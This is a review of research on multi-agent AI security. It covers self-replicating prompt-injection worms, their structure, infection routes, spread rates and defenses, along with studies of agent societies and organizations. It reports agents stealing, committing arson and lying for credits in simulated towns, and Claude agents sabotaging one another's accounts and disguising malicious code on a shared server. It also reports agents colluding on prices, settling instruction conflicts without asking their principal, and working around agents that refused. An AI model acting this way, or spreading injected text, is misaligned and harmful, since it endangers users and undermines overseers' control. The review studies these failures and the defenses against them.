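The attacker sends one email, which the assistant stores automatically. When the user later asks for a draft on a related subject, the search returns the attacker's email, and the model reads it along with the user's other messages. If the model follows the instructions in the attacker's email, the draft contains private details from the other messages and a copy of the attacker's text. The recipient's assistant stores the new email, and the process repeats.

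Cohen and colleagues divide the attacker's text into three parts. The first, j, is a jailbreak that gets the model to follow the rest. The second, r, tells the model to copy its input into its output, and the third, m, tells it to do something harmful. For a model G,

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

The symbol ‖ joins pieces of text, pre and suf are ordinary text on either side, and p₂ is what the harmful instruction produces, such as a list of private details. Because j, r and m appear in both the input and the output, the output can infect the next assistant.

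In tests on emails from the energy company Enron, about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. Cohen and colleagues called the attack "zero-click," but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this only means the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant still has to store the message, retrieve it and act on it. Cohen and colleagues built the assistant themselves, so their test showed that such a worm is possible, but not that it could spread through a commercial email service.

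Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari tested in *Prompt Infection* whether an attack could reach agents that never read outside material. One agent read a poisoned email, PDF or web page and passed its work down a chain of others, such as an editor and a writer. They compared a prompt that copied itself with one that only asked the first agent to pass on an instruction. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the prompt that didn't copy itself rarely compromised more than two agents. The self-copying prompt got further, but it succeeded about 20 percent less often than when every agent saw the full history, because it stopped spreading if a single agent failed to copy it.

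When larger teams shared their full history, the simpler prompt worked better for stealing data than the one agents had to copy, probably because agents didn't have to reproduce a long text while doing their part of the theft.

Some attacks in these tests failed for reasons other than refusal. When an attack failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injected prompt 66 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 9 percent. The older model more often did nothing or made a mistake.

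### Why a larger population adds little time

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked out how fast an infection can spread among agents that talk in pairs. Their agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads text and images, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and sent it to the other with a question. The other agent answered and added the image to its own album. The attacker's image contained small changes that made agents likely to pick it and to produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance.

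Let c_t be the share of agents that carry the image at the start of round t. A new carrier can appear only if the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't, which happens in a random pair with probability c_t(1 − c_t). The image then takes hold with probability β. With N agents there are N/2 pairs, so the expected number of new carriers is (N/2)βc_t(1 − c_t), or a share of βc_t(1 − c_t)/2. Each existing carrier also has a probability γ of recovering, which happens when newer images push the harmful one out of its album. Together, these give

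c_{t+1} = (1 − γ)c_t + βc_t(1 − c_t)/2

While carriers are rare, 1 − c_t is close to 1, so each round multiplies their number by about 1 − γ + β/2. β is halved because only questioners pass on images, and a carrier is the questioner in half of its chats. The infection grows if β > 2γ and otherwise dies out. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the number of carriers at first grows by 30 percent per round. The share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75 percent, where recoveries balance new infections. Raising γ to 0.4 would stop the growth.

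To find how long an infection takes, Gu and colleagues replaced the round-by-round equation with a smooth curve. Starting from one carrier in a large population, the number of rounds needed to reach a share c_T is

T = 2/(β − 2γ) × [ln N + ln(c_T(β − 2γ) / (β − 2γ − c_Tβ))]

Only the first term in the brackets depends on the population, and it grows with the logarithm of N. For one million agents with β = 1 and γ = 0, reaching 90 percent takes 2 × (13.8 + 2.2) = 32 rounds.

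The formula follows correctly from the smooth curve, but the curve rises a little too fast. On the curve, new carriers start infecting others before the round is over, so the number of carriers at first grows by a factor of 1.65 per round instead of 1.5. The table compares the formula with the original equation applied one round at a time.

| Agents | Rounds to 90 percent, formula | Rounds to 90 percent, one round at a time |
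|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 21 |
| 1 million | 32 | 38 |
| 1 billion | 46 | 55 |

With either method, multiplying the number of agents by a thousand adds fewer than 20 rounds to the attack. An attacker who had to jailbreak agents one by one would need a thousand times as long.

The simulations came close to these predictions. With 256 agents and one initial carrier, the round-by-round equation predicts 90 percent infection after 17 rounds, and the simulations took 16 to 19. In the best-known run, almost all of one million agents had produced the harmful sentence before round 32. The researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time, although a caption describes the infection as starting from one agent. At 1.5-fold growth per round, starting from one agent would have taken about 17 rounds longer.

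### When the assumptions fail

Random pairing lets any agent meet any other. Real teams are more structured, and a subagent might exchange messages only with its orchestrator. An infection would then stay inside one team unless some agent had contacts outside it. The time to reach every agent would depend more on those few outside contacts than on the logarithm of the population.

Spread also depends on what agents remember. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns in which agents met in random pairs and recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns and all 20 in the next smallest after 6.3, so doubling the population added little time, as the model predicts. But the infection spread this way only when agents rated the infectious prompt as highly important. When they rated it low, about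 2 out of 10, the infection died out after three turns because other memories displaced the prompt.

Limiting each agent's memory to an album of two images slowed the image attack but didn't stop it. In one version, 54 percent of agents with albums of two were producing the harmful sentence after 16 rounds, compared with 78 percent with albums of ten, but the figure for albums of two passed 90 percent by about round 23. Albums of six had the highest figure after 16 rounds, at 88 percent, probably because albums of ten contain more ordinary images that an agent might pick instead.

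Gu and colleagues also tested a population in which half of the agents ran on LLaVA and half on InstructBLIP. The image infected nearly all of them, but the researchers had designed it to work on both models. The test doesn't show whether an image made for one model would infect another, so using different models could still help against an attacker who doesn't know which ones a team uses.

The model also assumes that transmission and harm stay constant, which was not always true. When the researchers made smaller changes to the image, it kept moving from album to album, but in some runs its carriers stopped producing the exact harmful sentence, so counting carriers would have overstated the harm.

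### Worms in current agent software

The most extensive test on current software is *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent reads a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, and it can edit this file. The worm is a message that gets an agent to add the attacker's text to the file. From then on, the agent follows that text whenever it starts and passes it on in the chat channels it shares with other agents.

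Zhang and colleagues tried three routes of infection: a link to a web page, a recommendation to install an add-on (which OpenClaw calls a skill), and a direct message. They combined each route with each of three payloads. One gathered information about the computer, one wasted its resources, and one fetched further orders from the attacker. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the text, carried out the payload after a restart and passed the text on when it next received an ordinary message.

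| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route overall, perhaps because agents expect installation instructions to change their settings. They also carried the infection furthest, averaging 4.8 transfers in chains of up to five, compared with 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. Each agent rewrites a direct message, and the instructions became vaguer along the way, whereas a web page or skill stays the same however many agents use it.

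An infected agent could try up to three times to persuade another. The retries raised DeepSeek's infection rate from 54 percent on the first attempt to 78 percent, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as repeated conversation weakening the model's caution. But the increase could come from having more chances, since three independent attempts with a 54 percent chance each would succeed at least once 90 percent of the time.

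The researchers then used a model similar to the one in *Agent Smith* to project the spread through 40,000 agents. Assuming five contacts per agent in each cycle, 37 to 58 percent would remain infected even if operators cleaned up half of the infections every cycle. With only one contact per cycle and the average infection rate, the same cleanup would end the outbreak. No one has measured the real number of contacts, so the projection mainly shows how much the spread depends on that number. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where people may notice odd requests and other messages compete for an agent's attention.

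Attacks can also cross from one program to another. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) infected chains of three agents running on different frameworks without adapting the attack to each one. They tested only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both complied every time. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a demonstration called AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

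AI companies now look for these attacks themselves. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system, GPT-Red, had discovered self-copying injections in simulated workplaces (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, 2026). Agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, and also into code comments, according to Antipov (*Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, 2026). OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulations.

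### Stopping the text from coming back

Zhang and colleagues tested several defenses on four of the five models, which together had an infection rate of 65 percent. Adding general advice about caution to an agent's instructions lowered the rate to 55 percent. The strictest rules, which told the agent never to change its own settings because of a message, web page or skill, lowered it to 37 percent. The attacker's text was often already in the same file as these rules by the time they mattered, and agents tended to follow the more specific instruction.

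Blocking the commands that the payloads needed reduced the official success rate to zero, but agents still saved the attacker's text in 75 percent of trials and passed it on in 70 percent. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped the spread. It runs the agent's tools in a sealed-off environment and discards any changes at the end of the session, so the attacker's text never reaches the real settings file. The sandbox presumably also discards legitimate changes that the agent makes to the file.

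Few people seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for OpenClaw settings files and found that none of the 82 they could analyze had it switched on. Only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, so the true share could be well above zero. Of the owners of 36 backup files, 29 had set up a login check on who could use the agent, but this check does not stop an infectious message that arrives in a channel the agent already reads.

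Zha and Wang propose a more selective defense. They describe a worm as a sequence in which an agent saves text from an attacker, reads it back later and then does something risky. Their software tracks which text came from outside and stops the agent from reading saved outside text while the agent can still take risky actions. If the agent must read new outside material, the software blocks risky actions afterward. They prove that no worm can complete the sequence if the software intercepts every such read and labels all text correctly.

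The proof depends on a broad definition of risky actions, which includes sending messages to other agents or outside systems. Taken literally, the rule would stop an email assistant from answering an outside email until a separate check had cleared it. Zha and Wang report that normal work continued in their tests on one framework, but they give no figures for how much the defense slowed agents or how often it blocked harmless actions.

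### The cost in cooperation

An agent that distrusts every unusual message would rarely adopt malicious instructions from another agent, but it would also work poorly with other agents. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both effects in a simulated research laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious message meant to make the team damage the laboratory. They tested every combination of model and defense with 12 such messages, using each message three times.

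The researchers tested two kinds of defense: a safety instruction to watch for suspicious messages, and a "vaccine", which was a false memory of safely handling an unrelated malicious request. Each had a passive version, in which the agent was meant only to refuse, and an active version, in which it was also meant to warn or help the others. To measure cooperation, they gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how many the agents accepted.

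| Defense | Damage avoided, five models | Harmless instructions accepted, five models | Damage avoided, GPT-4o | Harmless instructions accepted, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

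With safety instructions, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) avoided damage in every run but rejected most of the harmless requests. The vaccines gave similar protection on average with almost no loss of cooperation, so the "tax" in the title applies mainly to the instructions. Perhaps a single worked example showed the agents what a malicious request looks like, while a general warning made anything unusual seem suspicious.

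The results varied a lot by model. The passive vaccine made no difference for GPT-4o mini, which avoided damage in half of the runs with or without it, but the active vaccine raised that rate to 86 percent. Safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, lowering the share of runs in which it avoided damage from 86 percent to 72 or 67 percent. With only 36 runs for each model and defense, smaller differences could be due to chance. Peigné and colleagues also tested only simple attacks, on models that are now old. Whether agents accept odd instructions is also a rough measure of how well a team works.

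Some defenses detect copying instead of asking the agents to be careful. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares a model's output with its input and blocks the output if they are too similar. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of harmless emails, or about three a week for a person whose assistant writes 200. The filter may do less well when agents reword what they pass on, which is mostly how malicious instructions spread in the simulated laboratory.

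Defenses worked better in combination in Lee and Tiwari's tests. Labeling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attack success rate by only 5 percent, but adding an instruction never to change the user's request brought the rate down to 3 percent. The attacks were written by hand, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automated ones might get past the labels. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues for limits outside the model on similar grounds, citing evidence that attackers who adapt to a filter can get past it more than 85 percent of the time.

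The threshold in *Agent Smith* suggests that defenders could also raise the recovery rate by spreading a cure. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) notes that such a cure has to pass between agents faster than the infection does, and faster than cured agents are reinfected. A defender who detects the infection late has a harder task than these conditions suggest, because it may already have reached most of the population.

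### Lost refusals or obedience to the wrong text

An infection can show either that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests or that it obeys text with no authority over it. *AgentWorm* mostly demonstrates the second. An agent that edits its own settings or lists the programs on a computer is doing nothing wrong if its owner asked for that. Zhang and colleagues say the attack is not a conventional jailbreak, because the agent reasons coherently but mistakes a peer's message for a legitimate update. Success rates also differed fairly little by payload type, at 69, 62 and 57 percent.

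Refusals limited the harm in some of these trials but were less effective against the spread. Kimi saved the attacker's text in 65 percent of trials and passed it on in 55 percent, but carried out the payload in only 48 percent, often because it blocked a suspicious command. Copying a paragraph into a message looks harmless, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to refuse it. This may be why OpenAI plans, as Cross reports, to train future models specifically against reproducing injected text.

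The image attack is closer to a loss of refusal. Gu and colleagues chose harmful sentences that LLaVA did not produce when asked directly, and the image made agents produce them. But the changes to the image caused this, and they might have worked just as well if a person had uploaded it. The attack on the simulated laboratory is harder to classify because one of the messages presented the sabotage as an emergency safety measure. No agent should cause that damage, but an agent that believed the message could have been trying to prevent harm.

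None of these experiments compares an infected agent with a person who sends the same message. Lee and Tiwari's labels suggest that telling a model that a message comes from another agent does little to make it more careful. Zha and Wang found that agents obeyed an attacker's text more often when software loaded it as part of the user's turn than as part of the system prompt, but they report the rates only as "high" and "lower." That would fit a model whose behavior depends on where text appears in its context and little on who wrote it.

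Researchers could separate the two failures by sending a harmless instruction, such as adding a favorite color to the settings file, through the same channels as a harmful one. They would also need to give the agent the harmful instruction directly, as its owner. If the harmless text spread just as well and the agent also followed the harmful instruction from its owner, the infection rate would mainly measure obedience to injected text. If the agent refused its owner but followed the same instruction from a peer, a refusal that held in ordinary conversation would have failed between agents.

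## Groups of models left to run for hours or weeks

Most of the experiments described so far ended after a few messages or rounds. Other researchers have left groups of agents running for hours or weeks, mainly reading one another's messages. The closed-society theorem does not cover these groups, because nobody retrained the models. If the agents became less cautious, something in their contexts caused it, such as saved memories or the behavior of the agents around them.

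### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for talking, voting, publishing and paying each other. They could save memories, keep a diary and record which agents were allies or rivals. Every agent steadily lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Agents could earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote, receive them as gifts or steal them. The town's rules banned violence, theft and arson, but nobody enforced them, and the agents had tools for all three.

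In four versions of the town, all ten agents ran on the same model. In the fifth, two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash. Emergence AI, which built the simulation, reported the crime totals below in its *EMERGENCE WORLD* blog post.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
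| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all died within about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all died within seven days) | 2 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

The Claude town was orderly but had little dissent. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent of them in favor.

The deaths are weak evidence about the agents' caution. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), and concluded that the original agents appear to have died from lack of energy, not from crime. The GPT-5-mini agents died out despite committing almost no crimes, while the Gemini agents committed hundreds and all survived.

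The prompts also made crime more likely. They described punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, although they added that violence was criminal. An agent called Anchor was a mediator but also had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict," partly through physical confrontations. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos," so an agent that set a fire may have been playing a role. The prompts may have inflated the crime totals, but they can't explain the differences between the single-model towns, since the Claude agents had the same prompts and committed no crimes.

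### Did the Claude agents pick up bad habits?

Akkil and colleagues use the term normative drift for the idea that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. As their main evidence, they compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in its own town with the share in the mixed one.

| Model | Town with only this model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
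| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The two Claude agents in the mixed town broke the rules 3 times in 8,168 actions. One of them, Kade, committed all three violations on the tenth day, when it threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the town library before then. The other Claude agent, Lovely, published a statistical analysis of the town's behavior and built a monument to agents that had died.

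Emergence AI describes this as Claude agents adopting "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But only one agent, Kade, did so, in one dispute with the agent that had burned down its home. Nobody burned down any homes in the Claude town, so Kade never faced the same provocation there. The numbers are also too small to show that Kade's behavior changed. It broke rules in 3 of its 4,122 actions in the mixed town. At that rate, it would still have had about a one in four chance of getting through its 1,826 actions in the Claude town without a violation.

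Researchers could distinguish retaliation from learned norms by adding a scripted criminal to the Claude town. In some runs the criminal would attack Kade, and in others only Kade's neighbors. If Kade broke the rules only in the runs where it was attacked, the cause would be retaliation.

It is also unclear what norm the Claude agents would have learned. Akkil and colleagues say they lived among a "high-violation majority," yet attribute the Grok agents' good behavior in the same town to a "low-violation majority." In their count by agent, Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. The other six non-Claude agents committed 18 in total, so most of Kade's neighbors committed few violations. (The blog post gives a higher total of 352 crimes for this town.)

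The largest change in the table is the drop in Grok's rate, but this may partly reflect the agents' roles rather than the company of other models. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were a scientist, an architect and an intelligence specialist, while the rate for the Grok town covers all ten roles. Roles can matter a great deal. In 26 runs of the rebuilt town, where every agent ran on a newer Grok model, Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. In the original mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini, so this role could not raise Grok's rate. A fairer comparison would put the same role on the same model in both towns.

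All the evidence for normative drift comes from one run of one mixed town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found the overall pattern consistent, but they published detailed results for only one run of each and present them as illustrations, not as causal claims. In the rebuilt town, five three-day runs under the same rules had from 2 to 123 crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had adjusted this town until crime was common, and two of them designed the enforcement system they were testing. Even so, a spread that wide makes it risky to attribute the difference between any two runs to the agents' neighbors.

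### Changes over time

A long run can reveal a gradual loss of caution that a short test would miss, but much of the misconduct in the towns started early. In the Grok town, agents were hitting each other within hours and five had broken the rules by the end of the first day, so the length of the run cannot have been the main cause there.

The Gemini town is harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues describe its crime total as rising almost in a straight line, which would mean the agents did not become less restrained over time. But a rougher count that includes attempts and mentions of crimes more than doubled, from about 37 a day in the first eight days to 80 a day afterward. In the mixed town, crime leveled off, and the researchers suggest the agents may have developed some restraint. Emergence AI gives the simpler explanation that seven of the ten agents had died.

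The clearest change over time was in the Claude town. Akkil and colleagues had another model check all 70,489 actions in the five towns for deception, then compared the suspicious ones with the record of credits. In the Claude town, the model flagged no actions during the first nine days and 29 after that. They confirmed that in 18 of these, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when it still had some. The other 11 belonged to announced experiments, in which agents spread false claims to see how the town would react. No other town had more than seven confirmed cases of agents begging under false pretenses in this way.

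These numbers overstate how much deception there was, because a lie told to five neighbors counted five times. The 29 actions came from about six episodes. The agents' memories had grown by then, but they had also passed more laws, and credits may have become harder to get. Restarting the agents on the tenth day with empty memories but the same laws and credits would show whether their history was the cause.

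None of the six confirmed deceptions in the mixed town came from the two Claude agents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the other models were a bad influence on them. This evidence is also weak, because if six deceptions were spread evenly among ten agents, any two agents would account for only about one.

Some published figures on drift come from simulations rather than measurements of running agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that task success falls from 87.3 to 50.6 percent over long interactions, based on a simulation of how agents might behave. This projection can suggest what to measure, but it is not evidence that real agents decline this way.

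### Three agents and one server

Agents in the towns had to find their own reasons to fight, but in another experiment, Anthropic researchers gave agents a reason. They told three copies of the same Claude model to convert a Python program on a shared server to a different programming language for each copy. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 per model.

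With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down competing programs. Some disguised malicious code as another agent's work. An Opus 4.8 agent planned to give its script a harmless-looking name so the others would have trouble stopping it.

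The models differed more in how they ended the conflict. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of episodes. Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes either ended with one agent forcing the others out or were still unresolved after four hours. In many of the truces, agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

The 98 percent figure measures how often the Mythos 5 agents made peace, including cases where they did so only after one agent had locked out the others. More capable agents could also take forceful steps faster. Anthropic concludes that agents do not simply get better at cooperating as their other abilities improve.

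Even when the agents kept the peace, they did not always follow their instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which language made the program run best, and the losers abandoned their assignments. In one case, the agent working in Rust proposed criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing them for that reason. A contest is much better than sabotage, but the agents settled the conflict between their instructions without asking the person who had given them.

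The researchers created the conflict by giving the agents incompatible instructions. They also gave them administrator privileges, which made it easier for one agent to disable another's account. Anthropic based the test on behavior it had seen in real use, but the results don't show how often such conflicts arise or how far they go when agents have fewer privileges.

They also don't show that agents treat other models worse than people. In its reasoning, a Mythos Preview agent described cutting off the other agents' access as "potentially harmful to real colleagues," so it may not have known they were models. It would be useful to compare episodes in which a human developer or a simple script, instead of rival agents, kept changing the program back. If the agent fought the script just as hard, the cause would be persistence against any obstacle.

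### Liars, hidden facts and prices

Anthropic also tested how well agents judge what others tell them. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so it could eventually catch the liar by comparing them. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent.

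Another test required agents to trust information that only one of them had. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favored the worse option, and only one agent knew each fact that favored the better one. Across 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups picked the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was right in nearly every case.

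So the agents could recognize the better option but failed to pool their facts. Anthropic notes that making agents more skeptical of everyone would help against liars but make this problem worse. The test covered ordinary decisions, but the same failure could be dangerous if, for example, only one agent knew that a backup was incomplete and the others then deleted the original files.

In a third test, three to eight agents sold the same product, which they all bought at the same wholesale cost. Each was told to maximize its own profit. In theory, sellers should keep undercutting one another until prices fall almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list.

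The explicit agreements are good evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers that compete hard should also end up at the same price, just a lower one, so what matters most is how far prices stayed above cost. Training may matter more than the presence of other agents. Anderson reports that Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses. According to Anderson, this behavior disappeared when Anthropic left out the part of Opus 4.8's training that covered running businesses and resisting hostile agents.

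### The same model alone and in an organization

In September 2026, Emergence AI ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions. How much the teamwork contributed depends on how often an agent working alone would have got around the same restrictions.

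*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organizations of agents, using five models and 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks were to write a business proposal, and were based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. One was to propose how a regional bank could increase its profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending.

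The proposal came from either a single agent or an organization of agents that emailed one another as managers, specialists and interns. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to simulate their discussions. Another model then scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using principles adapted from Anthropic's published document on how Claude should behave.

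On average, the organizations' proposals were better for business and less ethical. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher, partly because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. On a task about increasing painkiller sales, for instance, the single agent averaged 5.16 and the organization 3.42. Human raters who scored 74 proposals without knowing their source also found the gap, although their scores agreed only moderately with the model's.

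When an agent in one of these organizations refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued with those that cooperated. The agent that wrote the final proposal was then less likely to refuse. Safety training could therefore work as intended in the agent that refused and still have little effect on the outcome. Evaluators would miss this problem if they looked only at individual refusals, and could wrongly conclude that no agent had refused if they looked only at the final proposal.

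Most of the gap had other causes. Shen and colleagues found that agents working on a narrow part of a problem tended to lose sight of the ethical limits on the whole problem, and that cautious agents failed to correct the others. The same thing happened in a programming task, where the organizations wrote software to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They found the cheapest solutions, but these were also the worst at catching sepsis cases. Adding a review step alone did not close the gap.

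This is stronger evidence of a group effect than the simulated towns, because the model and the task stayed the same. Unlike the finance agent in Check Point's test, these agents didn't need to watch several peers break a rule first. But an organization differs from a single agent in several ways, including narrower jobs, more messages and more total work. To isolate the effect of narrower jobs, researchers could give a single agent only the cost specialist's assignment, with no emails from other agents. If it ignored ethics just as often, the narrow assignment would be the cause, and the other agents' influence would matter less.

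The researchers also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. They don't claim that every model shows the gap. The tasks were much shorter than the 15 days in the towns, so the results don't show whether the gap grows as an organization keeps working.

### Lost refusals, lost restraint and poor coordination

These studies measure different failures, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Shen and colleagues come closest to measuring how often agents stop refusing, but their results combine cases where agents stopped refusing with cases where other agents worked around a refusal.

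The agents on the shared server had no reason to refuse their task, since converting a program to Rust is harmless, but they lacked restraint toward other agents while doing it. Most crimes in the towns were similar, in that no user had asked the agents to punch anyone or set a fire. More training on refusing harmful requests might not help in these cases, because the harm comes from the method the agent chooses. Price collusion is a related failure, except that the agents treat one another well and harm customers instead.

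A poorly coordinated group can cause damage even if no agent does anything wrong. In one Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity each checked it up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. During one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Agents built on the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a shared project the same name. Clear rules for taking turns would probably help more than additional safety training.

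Only the hidden-facts test and the study of organizations compare a group with the same model working alone on the same task. The simulated towns, the shared server and the price-setting test have no such comparison. The scout test included only one model, the agent under study, so it measures trust in bad information but not the effect of a group.

None of these studies replaces one of the agents with a person, so they can't show whether models treat people better than they treat each other. They also don't show how much difference human supervision would make. On the shared server, agents often asked for a person to intervene, but usually after they had already sabotaged one another. Researchers could repeat the test with a person who checked in every half hour and answered questions. If the agents stopped fighting once they were told which language to use, the main problem would be that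 they had nobody to ask. If they kept sabotaging each other between visits, that kind of supervision would not be enough.

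## Live deployments: Moltbook and the Agents of Chaos study

Researchers designed the towns and shared servers where those groups of agents ran. Live systems have real owners, working email accounts and strangers with their own aims, so they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But an outside observer usually can't see an agent's instructions or repeat an event with one thing changed. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, observers often couldn't tell whether a model or a person had written a post.

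### How agents joined and what they posted

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent joined when its owner installed an add-on in OpenClaw, the agent program that *AgentWorm* later attacked, and confirmed the new account by email and with a post on X. The add-on put Moltbook on the agent's "heartbeat," a list of tasks that OpenClaw starts at regular intervals. Each time, the agent downloaded a file of instructions from Moltbook and followed them, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or posting.

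*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Some seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

Li also reviews the early security findings. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open and that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the same flaw to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

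The ratio of 88 agents per person is weak evidence of who wrote the posts, because most registered agents had posted nothing. Li's collection of the site's public content through February 5 has only 22,020 authors. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every linked X account controlled exactly one agent. The open database is a bigger problem for researchers, because it means a post under an agent's name might not have come from a model.

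### Telling agents from people by their timing

Li tried to separate the two by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each author with at least three posts, Li listed the times between consecutive posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

CV = s / m

Here m is the mean interval and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the intervals vary. Suppose one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the score is 0.18. If another agent's posts are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours apart, the mean is still 4 hours but the score is 1.44.

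| Score | Li's interpretation | Share of scored authors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Probably autonomous | 26.5% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 36.7% |
| Above 1 | Probably prompted by a person | 36.8% |

Nearly two thirds of authors posted too rarely to get a score. As a check, Li looked at who owned the agents. X accounts with no followers, which may be disposable, owned 18.3 percent of the most regular authors and 28.5 percent of the most irregular ones. Irregular authors also posted more promotional material. Both patterns are in the direction Li expected, but they are weak.

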